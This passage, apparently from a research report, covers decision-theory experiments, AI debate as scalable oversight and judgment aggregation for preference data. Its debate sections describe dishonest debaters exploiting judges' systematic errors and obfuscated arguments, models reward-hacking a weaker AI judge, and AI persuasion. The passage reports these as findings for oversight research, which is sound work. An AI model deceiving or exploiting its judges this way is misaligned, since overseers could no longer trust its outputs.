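Herweg and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Nielsen and Rehbeck. They suspected that absurd alternatives had made the standard axioms look better than they are, so they left the opposites out. They also called the rules "choice assistants", and let people review all their choices under an axiom together, including people who had followed it. Finally, they displayed the lotteries in a way that reveals a possible reason to break the axioms. In this pair, the columns are the possible results of one random draw, with prizes in euros:

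| Lottery | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0 | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| L2 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 30 |

L1 dominates L2. Both give a 20% chance of €30, but L1 gives a 62% chance of at least €9 and L2 only 58%. Yet if the draw lands in the last column, someone who picked L1 gets nothing and sees that L2 would have paid €30. A person who wants to avoid that regret might choose L2 even if they fully understand the rule.

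The main analysis covered 237 people and four axioms, or 948 cases. In 59% of cases the person never broke the axiom, and in 16% their behavior was hard to interpret. In the other 25%, the person clearly broke the axiom and then resolved the inconsistency. Herweg and colleagues called the violation a mistake if the person ended up wanting to follow the axiom and corrected their choices, and intentional if the person ended up not wanting to follow it and kept breaking it. About 70% of these violations were intentional and 30% were mistakes.

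The count includes people who never accepted the axiom. Herweg and colleagues reasonably include them because they want to know whether the axioms deserve their status as standards of rationality, and people who reject an axiom from the start are evidence against it. But these people have no hidden contradiction, so the relevant cases for a developer are those where people first accepted the axiom. Restricting the data to those cases lowers the intentional share by about 30 percentage points for each axiom.

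The next table compares the restricted figures with Nielsen and Rehbeck's. It covers only cases that people resolved entirely in one direction, and gives the share in which they gave up the rule.

| Rule | Nielsen and Rehbeck | Herweg and colleagues, people who first wanted the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 42% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 7% | 43% |
| Consistency | 0% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 0% | 63% |

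The comparison is rough because Nielsen and Rehbeck counted each violation, whereas Herweg and colleagues counted each person once per rule. Their consistency rules also differed, since Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated the same choice while Herweg and colleagues used lotteries with identical odds but paired the prizes differently. Still, the restriction does not remove the disagreement, and for dominance the difference is in the opposite direction.

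How the lotteries were displayed does not explain the gap either. Herweg and colleagues gave another 112 people the same problems in Nielsen and Rehbeck's plainer format, which does not show how the prizes line up. The intentional share was 83% for transitivity, 71% for consistency and 87% for branch independence, close to the 73%, 75% and 91% in the main analysis. The format did affect how often people broke the rules. Listing the prizes in order made it easy to see which lottery was better, and violations of dominance fell from 52% of people to none.

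The remaining differences in design might matter, but nobody has tested them one at a time. Leaving out the absurd rules may have made people less eager to endorse the others. Average endorsement was 61%, down from 85% in the earlier experiment, but Herweg and colleagues also changed the pictures, the explanations and the name for the rules. Seeing several violations together may have helped people notice that they disliked a rule. The experimenters' tone may also have mattered. Nielsen and Rehbeck told participants that their choices were inconsistent with the rule, whereas Herweg and colleagues reported only what the choice assistant would have picked.

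### Hearing an argument

Researchers have also tried giving people a reason to change their minds. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a hypothetical problem like Allais's, then showed them arguments about it. Violations of Savage's principle persisted, and Bayle and colleagues note that two recent studies with larger samples have confirmed this.

In the 2024 replication, 147 people made the choices for real money. Those who had broken the principle read an argument for following it, and those who had followed it read an argument for Allais's view. Everyone then chose again.

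| | Followed the principle afterward | Broke it afterward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed it at first | 54 | 33 | 87 |
| Broke it at first | 32 | 28 | 60 |
| Total | 86 | 61 | 147 |

Almost half the participants switched sides, but the number of violations hardly changed. The violations also became more systematic. At first, people broke the principle in Allais's direction about as often as in the reverse direction, for which nobody has offered a good argument. Afterward, 50 of the 61 violations were in Allais's direction. The arguments seem to have removed many careless violations and led to new, considered ones.

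The result shows that presenting an argument to only one side can mislead. If the researchers had given an argument only to the 60 people who broke the principle, violations would have fallen from 60 to 28, and the principle would have looked very persuasive. A developer who shows conflicts only to raters whose comparisons break a rule would likewise see raters move only toward the rule, because those who followed it get no reason to reconsider.

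Obedience does not fully explain why people switched. 53% of the people who read the argument for Savage's principle switched to following it, while 36% of those who read the argument for Allais's view switched to his pattern. If people had only been doing what the text recommended, the two rates should have been about equal.

### Whether corrections last

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) studied what happens when people review their choices repeatedly. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments, and 237 came back two to four weeks later to do it again. The researchers presented the same investment in different ways rather than explaining axioms. For example, a student might see a 50% chance of reaching a second stage with a 50% chance of a prize, and elsewhere a single 25% chance of that prize. If the student's choices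 differed, the researchers showed both on one screen and asked whether it made sense to choose differently or whether the choices should be the same.

The researchers also included placebos, which were pairs of choices that already agreed. Students who attended both sessions revised 46.0% of their inconsistent pairs so that the choices agreed, but changed only 1.9% of the placebos. So students rarely changed their answers just because they were invited to reconsider. When choices formed a circle, the researchers invited students to rank the options instead, and students did so 73% of the time.

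By the end of the second session, the share of possible inconsistencies that students showed had fallen from 22.4% to 8.4%, but the improvement only partly carried over between sessions. The average student had 1.1 sets of circular choices at the start of the first session, 0.1 at the end, and 0.8 at the start of the second. Most students faced different amounts of money the second time, so they could not repeat their corrected answers. They had fixed particular choices without greatly changing how they made new ones. Raters might do the same, so a developer who shows a rater one conflict should not assume that the rater will follow the rule in the next hundred comparisons.

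The students' reasons show that revising a choice does not always mean correcting a mistake. When students in the later group changed an inconsistent choice, they said in 46% of cases that they had made a mistake at first, and in another 38% that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Savage's account of correcting an error fits the first reason. The second suggests that the procedure helped create the preference it was supposed to reveal, which is the worry behind Armstrong's advice to keep questions short. When students kept an inconsistency, 57% of their answers were that the situations differed enough to justify different choices, and 25% were that some options were equally good.

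Reviewing did not reduce violations of every rule. One rule says that what might have happened instead should not influence a choice, and students broke it at almost the same rate at the end (14.2%) as at the beginning (13.9%). Benjamin and colleagues think some people may really care about what might have happened, though their own model of that concern did not fit the data.

### From lotteries to AI outputs

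Endorsing a rule does little to make people follow it, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to raters. Nielsen and Rehbeck, Bayle and colleagues, and Herweg and colleagues all found this, with different participants and rules. In the online replication, people broke the axiom 18% of the time if they had wanted to follow it and 19% if they had not. A developer therefore has no reason to expect raters who sincerely accept the rule about warnings to apply it in their comparisons.

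These rates of revision do not carry over to raters. Researchers chose many of the lotteries because they provoke violations, and the correction rate for a single axiom was 71% in one group of participants and 21% in another. The usual direction of revision also changed with the rule and the experiment. A developer has to ask raters about a particular rule to learn whether they would give it up or withdraw the comparison that violates it.

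People also have fewer ways to resolve a conflict between choices over lotteries than between ratings. The experimenter states the odds and prizes, so participants can't restore consistency by correcting a description, and the axioms allow no exceptions. An experiment with raters would need to let them correct the description or narrow the rule. Otherwise, it would count raters who would have done either as failing to resolve the conflict.

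Gilboa's test also assumes that people are the final authority on their own choices. This is plausible for someone gambling with their own money. But a rater who compares X and Y is judging on behalf of patients, and may stand by X after full reflection and still be wrong about which answer keeps patients safer. If the rater's role is to provide evidence, standing by X makes the judgment more informative but doesn't prove that X is safer.

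Many judgments of AI outputs are closer to moral judgments than to choices between lotteries, and reflection may be less reliable for moral judgments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order in which professional philosophers saw cases affected their judgments, which is a reason not to treat the result of one review as final. A researcher can write a choice between lotteries as a table that shows exactly where the options differ, but no such table can show how much an AI output's clarity makes up for a missing warning.

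The experimental methods transfer better than the numerical results. In a test of the running example, the developer could show some raters the rule, the description and their comparison together, and show others three judgments that already agree. If the second group also changed many answers, the review itself would be causing changes. The developer could also present an argument for clarity to raters who had chosen Y, so that raters could move in either direction. Including an absurd rule, such as one that favors answers with missing warnings, would reveal how many raters accept whatever they are shown. Each rater should see only a few conflicts per session, because the developer can't tell a rater who leaves a contradiction alone out of tiredness from one who has considered it and decided to accept it.

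## Exposing implications through debate

In the lottery experiments, researchers had to find each conflict before they could show it to anyone, whereas in a debate, AI systems look for the conflicts. Two systems argue before a human judge about which answer is better, and each can win by pointing out what the other leaves out. If the rater is the judge, one side has a reason to mention any fact the rater has forgotten and any rule the rater has failed to apply.

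Debate is a form of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't judge reliably by themselves. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) warns that ordinary feedback can train a system on the supervisor's "immediate, superficial volition" instead of the extrapolated volition that Yudkowsky had in mind. With debate, a developer doesn't have to predict what the rater would conclude after more thought, because the rater does that thinking before giving a verdict.

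### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe a game with simple rules:

1. Two AI systems see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads everything and picks the system that gave the most true and useful information.
4. One system's gain is the other's loss, and developers train both to win.

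Neither system has to defend a falsehood, since both may give the same answer. After training, developers can use the opening answers without holding a debate. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting.

In the running example, the question is whether patients should get X or Y, and the judge is the rater who chose X. The debater defending Y argues that X leaves out a serious known risk, and that an answer that states such a risk is better than one that doesn't. The debater defending X needs to refute only one of these claims.

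| Step under attack | Case for X | Reply for Y | What the rater must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description | X tells patients to ask their pharmacist about bleeding | That line never says that the medicine can cause bleeding | Whether one sentence states the risk |
| The rule | Y is so confusing that patients may take the wrong dose | Y gives the dose in its first line, and the side effect is more dangerous | Whether the rule holds for this pair |

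The X debater has to choose between these attacks. Irving and colleagues want a debater to lose if it abandons one argument for another, because a well-trained debater should start with its best argument. A debate therefore follows a single path through the possible arguments, and the choice of that path is evidence about the paths not taken. If a strong X debater attacks the description even though X plainly omits the risk, it probably had no convincing objection to the rule.

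The debate stops when one side expects that nothing more it could say would change the rater's mind. The rater's feeling of certainty is not a reason to stop, because the rater might feel sure of X after hearing how clear it is, and equally sure of Y one statement later.

Debate also avoids some of the work of detecting conflicts, since nobody has to record the rule in advance or translate it into propositions a computer can check. And it gives the rater an argument for keeping the comparison, which a list of conflicting judgments does not.

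### Why a short debate might settle a long question

Irving and colleagues support the idea with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require. They replace the human judge with a fast program that never misjudges the statements it checks. This judge alone can solve the problems in the class P, which a computer can solve quickly. If an AI system supplies a solution for the judge to check, the range grows to NP. If two systems debate perfectly, it grows to PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the calculation would take an extremely long time.

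For example, suppose a debater claims that exactly 30 of the 1,024 statements in a long document are false, and has to say how many are in each half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent picks that half. The debater then splits that half and gives a count for each part, and the process repeats. After ten splits, the two sides disagree about a single statement. The judge checks only that statement and the additions. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers.

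The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the judge makes no errors. If the judge misjudges 1% of statements at random, the final check is wrong only 1% of the time. But if the judge always misjudges the same ten or so of the 1,024 statements, a dishonest debater who knows which ones can win every time. The debater miscounts in the part of the document that contains one of those statements, so that the dispute ends there. The theorem therefore gives little assurance about raters who all miss the same implication, unless the debate makes them see it.

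Irving and colleagues acknowledge that human judges may fall short. People may show belief bias, judging an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and the paper asks whether they would give up mistaken moral sentiments after a debate. It suggests choosing questions on which people's unaided answers are biased, then measuring whether debates of two or three statements reduce the bias. Tversky and Kahneman's paired gambles would suit such a test, because one debater could win by adding the gambles together, a step most people skip.

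The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used an image classifier as the judge. The classifier identified 59.4% of handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won for 88.9% of the images. But the debaters could not misreport a pixel's value, so the experiment did not test whether a judge can recognize a false statement.

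### Obfuscated arguments

A dishonest debater can also win by making an argument too long to check. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. The dishonest side could often build a long argument with a fatal error that nobody could locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but the honest one could only say that each step had a small chance of containing the error. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated argument problem.

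They illustrate it with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, divides the possible factors into ranges, and asserts that no range contains one. At least one of these assertions is false, but to show which one, the opponent would have to find a factor, which could take longer than anyone can wait.

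The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because some honest ones are also long. Whether a long argument is honest or dishonest, one side says it is sound, the other says it must contain a mistake somewhere, and nearly every step the judge checks is correct. If one of 200 steps is wrong and the judge has time to check ten, the chance of finding the error is 5%. An expert may also know from long experience that a conclusion is right, but be unable to set out the reasons in steps that a layperson could check.

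Barnes and Christiano did find remedies for simpler tricks. In one trick, a debater made an ambiguous statement early on and reinterpreted it later. They dealt with this by saving a copy of the debater when it made the statement, so that the opponent could question the copy afterward. In the running example, this would stop a debater from counting every harmful side effect as "serious" in one round and only fatal ones in the next.

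### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a game between two AI systems. The prover makes an argument, and its opponent, the estimator, estimates how likely each part is to be true. The opponent no longer has to find the error.

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator states the probability that it is correct.
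2. The prover breaks its claim into a few smaller claims that would together settle it.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the smaller claims, including the chance that several are wrong together.
4. The prover picks one of them for the next round and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. The process repeats until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

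The prover receives a reward for correctly identifying the direction of the estimator's error and a penalty for getting it wrong. The amount depends on the size of the error. An error can be a mismatch between the estimator's probabilities in successive rounds or, in the last round, between its probability and the person's verdict.

Suppose a dishonest prover presents ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true but a 0% chance that all ten are true, so it rejects the conclusion. These probabilities are consistent, as in Makinson's preface paradox. If the prover picks a claim at random and objects that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten, when the claim is true, and loses 0.9 one time in ten, when the claim is false. On average, the prover therefore gains nothing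 by hiding the flaw.

An honest prover does better. In the running example, it supports Y with the rule and the description. If the estimator gives each a 95% chance of being true, the chance that either is false is at most 10%, so Y must be at least 90% likely to be better. If the estimator gave Y only 10%, its estimates would be inconsistent, and the prover would earn a reward for pointing this out. To make them consistent, the estimator would have to lower at least one of the two claims to 55% or less. If it lowered the probability of the description, the prover would choose that claim for the last round. The rater would then read X, confirm that the warning is missing, and show that the estimate was at least 45 points too low.

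Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with computing power comparable to the prover's can hold a dishonest prover's average reward close to zero, even if the argument is obfuscated. They also prove that an honest prover can earn a definite reward if it knows whether each smaller claim is true and its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong.

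If an argument needs all of its claims to be true, its ρ is the number of claims, which is 2 in the running example. Arguments that draw on many pieces of evidence can be more robust. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies find this has a ρ of 4, however many studies there are. When the prover breaks an argument down once, the guaranteed reward is 1/ρ², which is 1/4 for two necessary claims and 1/100 for ten.

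This safeguard also makes the method reject some true conclusions. If all the available arguments for a claim are unstable, the prover loses on average even when the claim is correct. This may be acceptable for preference data, because a long chain of uncertain premises is weak evidence against a rater's direct comparison.

It is unclear how many questions have stable arguments. Barnes raised this issue in a discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), and argued that the protocol doesn't solve the examples that first revealed the problem. In a July 2026 revision, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also corrected an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

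An early attempt to train systems this way failed. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, used a language model with 1 billion parameters as both prover and estimator on questions about long texts. The systems learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimates or settled into uninformative behavior. Guan and Hou argue that small scale is not the only cause, but they tested no large model. They also trained the estimator to match the verdicts of a stronger AI model, whereas in the original game it learns by competing with the prover.

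### Experiments with human judges

Before AI systems could argue well, researchers used people as debaters. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges questions about stories the judges had not read. The debaters had read the stories and could quote short passages. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after questioning a single adviser who defended the wrong answer half the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, the researchers found no difference between the two methods.

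Newer AI debaters have done better. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. They first asked each person about a general belief, such as whether supersonic passenger aircraft had ever existed, and recruited roughly equal numbers of people who were right and wrong about it. Participants then chose between two specific statements on the same topic. They chose again after either reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioning a single copy that defended one of the statements.

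| What people experienced | People | Correct before | Correct after | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, then the same question | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 to 68 |
| Single adviser, then the same question | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 to 73 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 to 57 |

The rise in accuracy after a debate on the same question was statistically significant (p = 0.028). The debate group started with unusually low accuracy, so it might have improved a little even if everyone had guessed again. But guessing would have produced many changes in both directions, whereas 19 people went from wrong to right and only four from right to wrong. An explanation can also make raters more confident without making them more accurate. With the single adviser, average confidence rose by 16 points, even though 18 people went from right to wrong and 16 from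 wrong to right.

The people who started with a false general belief gained the most from the debate, going from 20% to 44% correct, but they still got most answers wrong.

### Does a correction spread?

The related questions most directly test whether people follow through on what a correction implies. In one example, two sides debate US policy in the 1970s. One says the government restricted an existing market for supersonic flights, and the other says it only funded exploratory research. The later question is whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Someone who learns from the debate that supersonic airliners existed has good reason to choose the commercial flight, even though the debate never mentioned the accident.

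A rater faces the same task after a debate about X and Y. If the rater switches to Y but still chooses answers without warnings whenever they are clear and friendly, the debate has corrected one label without resolving the contradiction. Asking about X and Y again would not reveal that the contradiction remains.

After the debate, people answered 58.4% of the related questions correctly, compared with 50.6% of the different questions they had answered before it. Because the questions differed, the test compared the 58.4% with the 50% expected from guessing, not with the earlier score. The difference from guessing was not significant (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests). The 95% confidence interval ran from 49% to 67%, so the data are compatible with no effect and with a large one.

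Carro and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the benefit appears to transfer, because accuracy after the debate was almost the same on related questions as on the original ones. That comparison is weak because the two groups started nine points apart, and the uncertainty in the difference between their final scores was about 14 points either way. A better test would be to give the related questions to another group that had read no debate.

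The experiment could also have shown only a modest effect. Before the debate, 73% of the people in this group with a true general belief chose the correct specific statement, as did 31% of those with a false one. If the debate had given everyone the true belief, and they had then answered like the people who already held it, accuracy would have reached only about 73%. Even before the debate, general beliefs guided specific answers only loosely. The lottery experiments suggested the same, since students who corrected their choices often made similar mistakes a few weeks later.

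In both debate experiments, judges learned new facts. From the debate about supersonic flight, for example, they learned that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. But a hidden contradiction involves no missing facts. To test whether debate exposes one, researchers would first have raters confirm the rule and the description, then limit the debaters to what the raters had confirmed. Follow-up comparisons about other medicines would show whether the raters now applied the rule.

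### Persuasion

Judges may also change their minds for reasons unrelated to the truth. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that rhetorical style shifted human judges' verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it, whether or not that side was right.

AI systems are already more persuasive than skilled people in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people how strongly they agreed with a UK policy on a 100-point scale, before and after talking with a human or AI persuader. AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to prepare. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked with an AI system ended up supporting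 it, compared with 24–34% for the various groups of human persuaders. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children.

Much of the advantage came from the amount of information the AI systems supplied. When the researchers limited one system to a person's message length and writing speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. This result gives some support to the rule that debaters must keep their statements short.

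These conversations had one persuader, so they resemble Carro and colleagues' single adviser more than a debate. If a developer asks one AI system to explain a conflict to a rater, the rater is likely to be easily led. An equally capable opponent provides some protection. Irving and colleagues would use the same model for both sides, since a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent could not refute.

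An opponent doesn't help if the judge's own standards are at fault. Irving made this point in the discussion of the prover-estimator protocol, when a commenter asked about judges who always find cheerful claims more probable than gloomy ones. Debate is a shortcut for checking every step of an argument, so if people would reach the wrong answer even after checking every step, debate will reach it too. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a research plan from the UK government's AI Security Institute, therefore lists "good human input" among the conditions that debate requires, along with a solution to obfuscated arguments.

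### Questions without an answer key

All the accuracy figures above come from questions with known answers. In the running example, whether X states the risk has a known answer, so a developer can score debates about it the same way. How much clarity makes up for a missing warning is a question of value, so counting changed minds measures only persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues' policy questions were also questions of value, so their results don't show whether the people who switched sides ended up with better opinions.

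A developer has to define success differently for value questions, and one requirement is that the judge's opinion be stable. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for that opinion after each statement. If every new statement still changes the judge's mind at the end of the debate, the debate has not settled the question. The developer can also ask the judge again a week later, without repeating the arguments.

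The rater must also endorse the judgment that is used. After the debate, the rater sees both judgments side by side and says which one to use and why. Having forgotten about a side effect is a reason to discard the first judgment, but finding the second debater very convincing is not.

The result should also be the same whichever side speaks first. Irving and colleagues propose holding each debate twice with the order reversed, to remove any advantage from speaking first. Raters can hear the arguments for the first time only once, so a developer testing for such an advantage would assign different raters to each order. Reliably detecting a difference of ten percentage points would take about 400 raters per order, which is too many for a single pair of answers, but the developer could pool the results of many debates.

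A verdict can meet all three requirements and still be mistaken, because people can hold a prejudice firmly, endorse it and express it whatever the order of the arguments. These tests are best at identifying verdicts that a developer should not use, such as one that reverses when the other side goes first.

### From verdict to training label

Suppose ten raters compare X and Y, and eight choose X. After they hear a debate, five of the eight switch to Y, and nobody switches to X. The developer could train on these judgments in several ways, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives a different result for each.

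| Treatment of the five raters who switched | Weight for X | Weight for Y | Fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the debate | 8 | 2 | X ahead by 1.39 |
| Replace their old labels | 3 | 7 | Y ahead by 0.85 |
| Keep all old and new labels | 11 | 9 | X ahead by 0.20 |
| Keep their old labels at half weight | 5.5 | 2 | X ahead by 1.01 |
| Record them as unresolved and leave them out | 3 | 2 | X ahead by 0.41 |

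Replacing the old labels is the only option that puts Y ahead. It makes sense when the raters recognize that they overlooked something, or when debates have improved accuracy on similar factual questions. The new labels will still contain errors. Carro and colleagues' judges were wrong 42% of the time after the debate, so a developer who can look up the fact should do that instead.

Keeping both labels preserves the most information, but pooling them treats a lapse and its correction as equally good evidence. A better way is to mark each label as "before" or "after" and train the reward model to predict the two separately. The developer can then train the AI system on the "after" scores and use the difference between the "before" and "after" scores to find other answers that raters are likely to misjudge.

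Lowering the weight of the old label suits a rater who now doubts it but has not settled on a replacement. The table's weight of one half is arbitrary, and the rater's confidence after the debate could provide a better one. When Carro and colleagues pooled debates on the same question with those held before group discussions, 61% of post-debate judgments were correct, compared with 74% of those made with confidence of at least 75 out of 100. By the log-odds rule used earlier for repair, a label that is 74% reliable should get more than twice the weight of one that is 61% reliable. Michael and colleagues' judges gave probabilities instead of a choice, and a reward model can train on those directly. On value questions, however, nobody can check whether confident raters are right more often, and the single adviser raised confidence without raising accuracy.

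A conflict should be recorded as unresolved if the rater cannot decide or if the verdict depends on who spoke first. Irving and colleagues would reward a debater for arguing successfully that a question is too hard to settle, but not so readily that every debate ends this way. Leaving out only the raters who switched would bias the data toward those whom the debate did not move. If most raters are undecided, leaving out the pair altogether is better. The developer can still use the record. For example, if raters can't choose between a clear answer and one with a warning, the developer can ask the AI system for a clear answer that includes the warning.

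Since human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues also propose training a reward model to predict the judge's verdict from the debate. The model's input then includes the arguments about the missing warning, which an ordinary "chosen" and "rejected" pair leaves out. Developers can check its predictions against the verdicts of people shown the same debates.

Another way to save human time is to use an existing AI model as the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a test on mathematics problems in which a weaker model judged a stronger one. Without an opponent, the stronger model quickly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. With debate, the judge stayed accurate throughout training, although the researchers had to constrain the players to stop the critic from exploiting the judge instead. But in a study by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2's accuracy as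 a judge rose from 85% to 90% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Success with an AI judge in mathematics is also poor evidence of how human raters would weigh clarity against a warning.

A verdict on X and Y doesn't settle what to do with other pairs the same rule covers. The evidence that corrections spread is too weak to justify reversing all those labels after one debate. The developer could instead ask the raters who switched to compare a sample of the other pairs. If they now choose the answers with warnings, the developer has some grounds for applying the rule more widely. If they don't, they may have accepted an unwritten exception, or corrected one comparison without seeing what it implied for the rest.

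## Combining many raters whose judgments conflict

Debate and repair have so far dealt with one rater's contradictions at a time, but developers train reward models on labels from many raters. Making each rater consistent would not be enough, because majority verdicts can contradict one another even when every rater is consistent.

### The discursive dilemma

Legal scholars noticed the problem in courts with several judges. Under contract law, a defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract (p) and the defendant broke it (q). Suppose three judges vote as follows:

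| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but by majority vote on each question the court finds that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant is not liable. This kind of inconsistency is called the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit (2002) give a more extreme example in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. Three workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different condition, so every condition passes by two votes to one, but all three vote against the purchase.

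The same can happen with raters. In the running example, let p be the description that X leaves out a serious known risk and Y states it. Let q be the rule that an answer stating such a risk is better than a clearer one that leaves it out. Suppose the raters agree that nothing else could make Y better, so a consistent rater prefers Y exactly when they accept both p and q. If three raters voted like the judges, a majority would accept p and a majority would accept q, but a majority would still prefer X.

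Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, shows that majority voting avoids this problem exactly when no minimal conflicting set contains more than two judgments. Any two majorities share at least one person, who accepts both judgments, so if that person is consistent, the two judgments are too. Three majorities may have no member in common. In the table, majorities accept p, accept q and deny "p and q", but no single judge does all three. The conflict in the running example contains three judgments, as does a cycle of three comparisons, so majority voting can fail in both cases.

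### List and Pettit's impossibility theorem

Other voting procedures have the same trouble. List and Pettit consider any procedure that turns individual yes-or-no verdicts into group verdicts on a list of propositions that includes p, q, "p and q" and the denial of "p and q". They ask it to meet three conditions:

- Universal domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of individual verdicts, provided that each person's verdicts are complete, consistent and logically closed. Complete means that the person accepts either each proposition or its denial.
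- Anonymity: the result stays the same if people swap their sets of verdicts, so nobody's opinion has special weight.
- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on which people accept that proposition, and depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

List and Pettit prove that no procedure meeting these conditions always gives group verdicts that are complete, consistent and logically closed.

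The court example shows why this is so for three people. Two judges accept p, two accept q, and two accept the denial of "p and q". Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters, so the group must treat these three propositions alike. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept "p and q", which entails p, which it has rejected. Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2012) point out in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* that with an even number of people, a tie is enough to make the conditions conflict. If half the group accepts p and half rejects it, the conditions require the same verdict on p and on its denial.

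Systematicity is the easiest condition to doubt. It prevents a group from treating facts about an answer as more basic than the choice between answers, and from using the logical links between propositions to settle a dispute. List and Pettit call it somewhat more controversial than the other two.

### Ways out

Most practical procedures give up systematicity or completeness. A group can vote on the premises p and q and derive the conclusion from the results. It can vote only on the conclusion and leave the premises undecided. Or it can look for the nearest consistent set, meaning the consistent set of group verdicts that disagrees with the fewest individual verdicts. For the court, there are four candidates:

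| Candidate verdicts on p, q, "p and q" | Differs from judge 1 | Differs from judge 2 | Differs from judge 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| yes, no, no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| no, yes, no | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| no, no, no | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Three candidates tie, and each is the complete opinion of one judge. The court would need a further rule to choose among them.

List and Pettit also describe a supermajority rule. With three propositions, the group accepts a proposition only if more than two-thirds of its members do. Fewer than a third of the members then reject each accepted proposition, so at least one member accepts all of them. If that member's judgments are consistent, so are the group's. However, the group may decide very little under this rule.

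| Procedure | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on premises | yes | yes | yes |
| Vote on conclusion | undecided | undecided | no |
| Nearest consistent set | tied | tied | tied |
| More than two-thirds | undecided | undecided | undecided |

Ordinary preference learning resembles a vote on the conclusion, since developers collect comparisons and seldom ask for reasons. If three raters voted like the judges, X would win by two labels to one. If the developer instead had the same raters vote on the description and the rule, and worked out the winner from those votes, the label would be Y. Asking for reasons instead of comparisons can therefore reverse a training label even if every rater is consistent.

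A premise vote makes most sense when people can judge the premises better than the conclusion. For example, raters can check whether X mentions the side effect more easily than whether X is the better answer. But a premise vote can overrule a group that agrees unanimously on the conclusion, as it would if the three workers used it to decide about the safety device. People may also disagree about which judgments are the premises. A rater who is sure that X is better could treat that as a reason to reject the rule. List and Pettit know of no independent way to tell which judgment should come first.

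### One rater's repair can decide the result

The theory normally assumes that each person is consistent. List and Pettit admit that this is a "tough constraint that will not often be met in practice". Dropping the assumption doesn't weaken their theorem, because a procedure that fails for consistent people also fails for a wider group that includes them. But inconsistent raters can defeat supermajority rules as a way around the theorem. If every rater accepts the description and the rule and prefers X, the contradiction is unanimous, and no supermajority rule will remove it. A premise vote and the nearest-set rule still give consistent results, because both exclude contradictory group verdicts.

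Suppose that only one of three raters has a hidden contradiction.

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Rater 2 | yes | no | no |
| Rater 3 | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Rater 3, from the running example, accepts the description and the rule but prefers X. The majority verdicts contain the same contradiction. A developer could make rater 3 consistent by changing any one of that rater's three verdicts, leaving raters 1 and 2 as they are. Each option takes one change, so counting changes gives no reason to favor one over another.

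| Repair | Rater 3 becomes | Majority becomes |
|---|---|---|
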